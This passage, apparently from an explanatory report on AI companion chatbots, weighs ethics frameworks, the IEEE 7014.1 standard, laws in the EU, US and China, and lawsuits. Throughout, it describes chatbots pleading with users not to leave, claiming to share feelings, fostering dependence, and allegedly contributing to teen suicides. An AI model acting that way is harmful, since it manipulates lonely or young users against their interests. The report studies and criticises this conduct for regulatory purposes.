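The frameworks overlap on much of what the team should do. The team should write down what the notes are for, show them to Walter and let him delete any of them. It should not use them to predict when he is most likely to renew his subscription. The app can ask how Thursday's game went, but it shouldn't act hurt because he was out. The team should also tell him what will happen to his notes if the app closes, and direct him to a person if he is in distress.

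The frameworks conflict over the anniversary message. No one can show that the app has been thinking about Ruth, so the message blurs the line between performing care and feeling it. Under *Ethically Aligned Design*, the message might be acceptable if Walter had agreed to this kind of pretence and an outside authority had approved it. *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the IEEE 7014.1 working group, acknowledges that the question has no easy answer.

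The team could have the app write, "Today is a year since Ruth died. Would you like to talk about her?" This message uses the memory and is kind and true, but it will probably comfort Walter a little less. In the experiments by Rubin, Perry and colleagues, believing that a person had written a reply mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling, and this message doesn't claim to share Walter's feelings. The team can therefore reduce the conflict but can't remove it. The honest message still seems the better default, because Walter can have most of the comfort without being misled.

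Walter might tell the team that he knows the app is software, finds the reminders insulting, and wants it to say it missed him. Respect for his autonomy supports giving him what he asks for. But for Gabriel and colleagues, respecting autonomy also means avoiding behaviour that fosters excessive dependence, so the same principle supports both sides. A reasonable compromise would let Walter choose fewer reminders and affectionate language that is openly presented as fiction. The app would still answer honestly whenever he asked what it was, and he couldn't turn off its referrals to human help.

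Memory creates a conflict between care and privacy. The app can only attend to Walter's needs if it remembers them, but the 2017 IEEE committee wanted organisations to limit how much data they keep and for how long. The more the app remembers, the more a thief or a new owner of the company could learn about him. The notes will also describe his daughter, who never consented. The team could have notes expire after a year unless Walter chooses to keep them, which would protect him by default but erase things he assumed a friend would remember.

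Watching for dependency makes this worse, because it means inferring Walter's state of mind from his private conversations. If few users are dependent, most flags may also be false alarms, as with the workplace distress detector. A flag is therefore enough reason for the app to ask Walter how his week has been, but not to lock him out. Screening users only when they sign up wouldn't solve the problem either. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (forthcoming, 2027), argue that some vulnerabilities emerge through the interactions. Walter might be doing well when he joins and become dependent after months of evening chats.

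The hardest question is how to weigh benefits to some users against harms to others. A trial of the new features with 1,000 people might leave 80 of them clearly less lonely and make 20 dependent. Ong's rule compares the benefits and harms to the person affected, but here some people benefit and others are harmed. The features may pass if the team applies the rule to the average user, but they fail for the 20 dependent users if the team applies it to each person. Neither Ong nor Gabriel and colleagues set an acceptable ratio of people helped to people harmed, and the answer should depend partly on how severe the dependence is and whether the team can undo it.

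The team can at least measure the ratio. Gabriel and colleagues call for randomised trials of long-term use. The team could randomly assign consenting volunteers to versions of the app with memory, affectionate speech, both or neither. It should measure how often they see other people as well as how much they like the app, and decide in advance what result would make it stop. If memory alone produced most of the benefit, the team could leave out the affectionate speech and avoid the most difficult conflicts.

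### Do voluntary standards have any force?

Development teams can ignore recommended practices because no one fines a company for departing from them. Companies that profit from long conversations have the most to lose by following these practices, so those that adopt them may mostly be the ones that were already careful. A company could also advertise its support for a standard while changing very little.

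McStay argues that *soft law*, meaning norms without legal penalties, works alongside legislation. In the 2024 interview, he pointed out that some governments have no plans for detailed AI laws, so standards may be the main guidance there. In *Soft law for unintentional empathy*, McStay and Bakir write that soft law can complement hard law when a criticism is subtle but significant, when guidance has to anticipate future problems, and when developers need detailed recommendations. Emulated empathy fits all three situations. A legislature would struggle to write a rule on when warmth becomes misleading, and might have to rewrite it for each new kind of product.

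A detailed standard also makes it easier to check whether a company is doing what it promised. An auditor can check whether an app explains weak empathy to new users and repeats the explanation in long sessions, but would find it much harder to check whether a company "respects autonomy". Easier checking is the main advantage of IEEE 7014.1 over broad statements of principle, and it makes it riskier for companies to falsely claim that they support the standard.

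*Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) argues for combining soft law with regulatory safeguards. A year later, McStay wrote that a standard has little effect until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement requirements or compliance guidance. This concession is more credible because he chairs the working group and has reason to talk up its influence.

Standards can also have an effect through the courts. Emotional AI Lab presents IEEE 7014.1 as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. If a family sues a company over a suicide, a published recommendation to steer distressed users towards human help makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have expected it to do so. This could apply even if the company never adopted the document. But the document could also help a company whose product was still dangerous, if a court treats following the recommendations as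 proof of reasonable care.

Professional norms can have some effect without a court or regulator. Ong accepts that guidelines carry no "hard" power, but expects them to clarify what a field considers acceptable and to encourage universities, journals and funders to adopt their own policies. Funders have leverage, as the Stanford panel showed, because researchers need their money. Companies are at least willing to talk, though doing so doesn't commit them to anything. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI had people at a Stanford workshop on AI companions in November 2025, co-organised with Anthropic.

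Large buyers can also press developers to follow standards. A hospital or care home could refuse to buy a companion that doesn't follow IEEE 7014.1. Ong similarly wants operators to demand proof of accuracy before they sign. Walter pays for his own app and has probably never heard of the standard, so for products like his, the pressure has to come from regulators and courts.

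## Laws on AI companions and emotional influence

Legislators and courts have begun to treat four things as wrongs: hiding that a chatbot is a machine, manipulating its users, making them dependent, and failing them in a crisis. Rules on disclosure and crisis response are the easiest to apply, and New York and California already have both. The EU bans manipulation only where significant harm is likely, so the ban probably doesn't cover most of what companion apps do to keep people talking. China restricts designs that make people dependent, and the EU has proposed doing so for minors. However, nobody has a reliable way to show before release that a product meets such a rule.

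Most of these laws are very new. As late as May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that very few countries had proposed legislation on AI companions and that the EU had no specific framework for them. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Main wrong | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Applies since February 2025 | Manipulation and exploitation | Everyone, with a separate ban for vulnerable groups |
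| New York's companion law | Applies since November 2025 | Hidden identity, failure in a crisis | All users |
| California's SB 243 | Applies since January 2026 | Hidden identity, failure in a crisis | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| China's companion rules | Apply since July 2026 | Dependence, hidden identity, failure in a crisis | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Hidden identity | Everyone |
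| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed in September 2026 | Dependence | Under-18s |

### Hidden identity and failure in a crisis

New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

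California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across conversations, so it may reach general assistants that nobody sells as companions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and they may not run it without a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. According to Child AI Safeguards, a compliance website, operators must also filter explicit content for minors.

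Outsiders can test much of this, for example by typing a message that hints at suicide and checking whether the chatbot refers them to a crisis line. But a crude keyword filter could pass that test and still miss someone who hides their despair. From July 2027, operators in California must report their number of crisis referrals each year, but a high number could mean either good detection or many false alarms.

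Disclosure rules are easy to meet but do little for people like Maya, who already knows that she is talking to software. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't even require disclosure where it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI, as Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*. None of these rules stops a chatbot from claiming to have feelings once it has disclosed that it is an AI.

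Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 US state bills on chatbot safety. One of them, California's SB 300, would add measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the bill cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026.

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described the states as acting where Congress had not. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. They conflict with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless". The Office of Senator John Curtis's *SAFE KIDS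 Act* (2026) summarizes a federal bill that would require a yearly independent child-safety audit of each chatbot provider and a notification when a child faces an imminent risk of serious harm.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only if several conditions hold together. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator, lists four:

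1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" make the ban easier to apply to systems that have no intentions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that its chatbot learned during training to plead.

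The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In the experiments by De Freitas's team, manipulative farewells kept people chatting a little longer, but losing a minute is not significant harm. Suppose a companion pleads with a student every night for months to keep chatting, and she loses so much sleep that she fails her exams. That might count as significant harm, because the European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow regulators to consider how small effects add up. The regulator would still need evidence that the pleading, rather than insomnia she already had, was likely to cause the harm.

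Because of the threshold, the ban covers process harm only when it comes with serious outcome harm. By contrast, the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education requires no proof of harm. The manipulation ban has a threshold because it could otherwise make trivial cases illegal. Advertisements, charity letters and ordinary salespeople all work partly on people's feelings. The maximum fine is also severe, at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

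Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the harm threshold is the same. A companion that took advantage of a thirteen-year-old's inexperience could fall under it. Walter, at 74, might qualify because of his age. A lonely man of 40 might not, because the article doesn't mention loneliness and it is unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

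Consumer law may eventually cover milder manipulation of adults. In April, Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argued that existing EU rules were insufficient for AI companions and made three proposals for the planned Digital Fairness Act. The Commission published its proposal for the act on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) describes a leaked draft that covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating a relationship. The draft would also have let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on the proposal.

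### China's rules on dependence

China's rules apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, whatever the user's age. Providers must remind users of the time after more than two hours of uninterrupted chat. If users show signs of excessive dependence, providers must alert them, for example with a pop-up notice that the content is AI-generated. Providers must also intervene when users are in extreme distress. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quotes a law professor who suggested that systems could offer supportive replies in milder cases and alert a designated contact in serious ones.

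The two-hour reminder is easy to check but only loosely related to dependence, since heavy users may not be dependent and dependent users may chat only briefly. The pop-up requires the provider to infer dependence from private messages, and most users already know the information it contains.

Another Chinese rule is much better targeted. Yang reports that when a user asks to stop, the service must stop immediately and may not keep the user engaged. This forbids the farewell tactics that De Freitas's team found. A regulator can use the same kind of audit to check compliance, without anyone having to prove that the user was harmed.

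The rules also give users the right to delete their chat histories and to copy them, so someone who loses a companion is entitled to keep the record. Providers may not share the histories with third parties without consent unless the law requires it.

The platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao responded by suspending customised romantic companions, recreations of the dead and chatbots built around a character. These suspensions seem to go further than the published rules, which bar virtual partners for minors but not for adults. A company that can't tell whether its romantic character "induces" dependence may find it safer to remove the character, and adults who were attached to it then lose it.

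### The EU's proposed limits for minors

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would restrict children's social media accounts and regulate chatbots. Under Article 14, providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse information from a minor's past conversations. They would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. A chatbot that is part of a social network or game could not switch on automatically, and minors would have to be able to opt out easily.

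Politicians have described the proposal as broader than it is. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors. Zarkos points out that Article 14 applies only when a simulated relationship is likely to create dependence, and doesn't ban human-like behaviour, an emotional tone or a feeling of closeness.

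Article 14 covers general chatbots as well as dedicated companions, which is sensible because teenagers confide in general chatbots. In June 2026 the UK, by contrast, announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay criticised the plan because teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner.

The proposal sets no minimum age for chatbots, although members of the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Children would instead get access through parental tools. A survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) reports that 40%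 of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with it.

### Could a provider prove compliance before release?

Suppose a company must show that its companion chatbot for teenagers is unlikely to create emotional dependence before releasing it. The company could start by testing with simulated users whether the chatbot pleads when someone leaves, claims to be irreplaceable or discourages the user from seeing friends. Such tests are cheap and can cover thousands of conversations. A good result shows that the chatbot rarely does things that seem likely to foster dependence, but teenagers could still become dependent on a chatbot that is merely patient and always available.

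The company could then measure how teenagers respond. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared chatbot replies written in a relational style with matched replies in a more transparent style. The adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot and trusted it more. A company could run such a test within weeks, but trust in a few written replies does not show that teenagers would become dependent on the chatbot.

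A longer trial would be more convincing, but it would have to be large. If *n* teenagers use the product and none becomes dependent, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n.

If a trial of 300 teenagers found no cases of dependence, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 5,000 dependent users in a service with 500,000 minors. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take a trial of about 3,000 teenagers with no cases. Both figures hold only if the trial lasts long enough for dependence to appear and researchers can recognise it, and they have no agreed test. The company would also be exposing children to a product to find out whether it harms them.

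A literal demand for proof would therefore block every companion for minors, including harmless ones. A regulator could more reasonably ask for behavioural tests, a modest supervised trial and a plan for handling problems that appear later. Most of the useful evidence would then come after release. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) notes that the proposal would exempt micro and small enterprises from monitoring risks during that period. This exemption is hard to defend, because a company with 30 employees can run an app that hundreds of thousands of teenagers use.

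Roeingh also finds a gap in Article 14, which doesn't expressly address how developers train models. Preference training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable even if nobody designed it as a friend. The phrase "system behaviours" may cover this, but a small company that builds its app on another firm's model would have limited power to change that behaviour.

### The memory dilemma

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that he has been thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday writes that he couldn't sleep again. A chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation has reason to ask whether he is safe, while one that doesn't may suggest less screen time before bed. But memory also lets a companion chatbot bring up a lonely child's quarrel from the day before and tell her that it missed her. Roeingh calls this a paradox because the same feature can deepen a child's bond with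 the chatbot and reveal that the child is in danger.

The KIDS Act bans the reuse of past conversations by default but makes an exception where safety requires it. A provider can't know in advance which remarks will matter for safety, so to use the exception well, it has to analyse every conversation for signs of danger. In doing so, it builds up the kind of sensitive information the rule is meant to limit.

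A provider could reduce the conflict by storing a short safety note separately, such as "mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday", and deleting it after a set time. The chatbot could consult the note when responding to signs of distress but not when making small talk. Some conflict would remain, because "Are you feeling any safer than last night?" is the right question to ask, but it also shows that the chatbot remembers, which can make a child feel cared for. The risk of attachment is worth accepting in this case because the chatbot could otherwise miss a possible suicide.

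The default is easier to justify on privacy grounds than as a way to limit attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory did little to make adults more attached, although children might respond differently. According to Roeingh, the proposal justifies the default partly on the grounds that memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information. That concern holds even if people grow just as attached to chatbots without memory. EU data protection law already covers such information. Zarkos explains that it governs whether and how a company may process the data, whereas Article 14 would govern how the product carries a relationship from one conversation to the next.

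New York's definition creates an odd incentive to build companions without memory. The law covers companions partly because they retain information about past conversations, so an app that retained none might escape the duty to detect suicidal thoughts.

### Lawsuits and complaints

Families and regulators have also used general laws on product safety, consumer protection and privacy. Few of these cases have produced findings, so the table separates allegations from authorities' decisions. Mills is the source for the settlements, the Replika cases and the Texas investigation.

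| Case | Allegation or subject | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Families against Character.AI | Chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides | Five lawsuits settled in January 2026, with no court finding |
| Parents of Adam Raine against OpenAI, August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide | OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Three organisations against Replika's maker, Luka, January 2025 | Deceptive marketing and manipulative sales tactics | A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), not a ruling |
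| Italy's data protection authority against Replika's maker, 2025 | Age checks, legal basis for using emotional data, transparency | The authority found violations and imposed a €5 million fine |
| Texas attorney general and Character.AI, March 2026 | Deceptive mental health services aimed at children | An investigation, not a finding |

The only finding in the table concerns privacy and age checks. No authority listed there has ruled that a companion illegally made someone dependent. The settlements with families give other courts no ruling to follow, but they don't show that the families' claims were weak, because companies settle strong cases as well as weak ones.

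One of the settled cases produced an important preliminary decision. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what caused the boy's death.

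Causation is likely to remain the main dispute in such cases. If the user was already depressed, the company will say that the illness would have led to the same outcome. The logs can show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. SB 243 sets a specific duty, so a family could point to a missing crisis referral instead of arguing about how a chatbot should reasonably behave. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but they would still need to show that the violation led to an injury.

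General platforms also face complaints. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* describes the Dutch non-profit's challenge to Snap over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. SOMI argues that warning children not to share sensitive information is not enough when the product encourages them to talk. In the United States, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, without accusing any of them of breaking the law.

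### Objections to regulating companions

Critics of such laws in the United States often start with free expression. A chatbot pleads, flatters and consoles in words, so a rule against fostering dependence partly restricts what it may write. Ambrose, of the technology think tank ITIF, argues that legislators wrongly copy some social media policies for chatbots, including content restrictions. Defenders of regulation can reply that consumer law has long restricted misleading statements made to sell something, and that "leaving will hurt me" looks much like one when it comes from a paid app. This reply works well for rules against false claims and against making it hard for users to leave, but less well for a broad duty to avoid emotional closeness, which could also restrict honest comfort and fiction that an adult has asked for.

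Adults may also object that their attachments are their own business. Most of the Western rules give adults information and crisis referrals but leave them free to keep a companion. A right to leave without being pestered gives users more choice. The objection applies more strongly to China, where adults lost companions they had chosen, and some grieved for them.

Protecting only minors creates another problem, because providers have to find out who is a minor. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the Act's safety rules would apply by default unless age checks had established that a user was over 18. An adult who refused the check would get the version for minors. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its age estimates are right for 90% of the minors but wrong for 5% of the adults. Then 10,000 minors would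 get the adult version, and 45,000 adults would have to show further proof or accept the restrictions. Linking an identity document to someone's most intimate conversations would also be dangerous if the data leaked. A separate service could do the check and tell the provider only whether the person is over 18, which would reduce that risk but not the errors.

Parental controls raise a similar worry about privacy within the family. Mullin (2026) makes this objection to one federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. A ten-year-old needs more supervision than a seventeen-year-old, and alerting a parent could endanger a teenager whose problem is that parent's violence. Rules can allow for this by loosening controls with age and sending some alerts to a crisis service instead of a parent.

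The most serious objection to restrictions is that they may take support away from people who have little else. *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (Zarkos, 2026) proposes targeting design features that foster dependence or weaken young people's agency, rather than treating every emotionally meaningful conversation as harmful. How companies respond will depend heavily on a law's wording. A cautious company may remove its companion entirely if a law forbids "dependence" without specifying its causes. If the law instead forbids companions from pleading with users not to leave, the company can remove that behavior and still offer emotional support.
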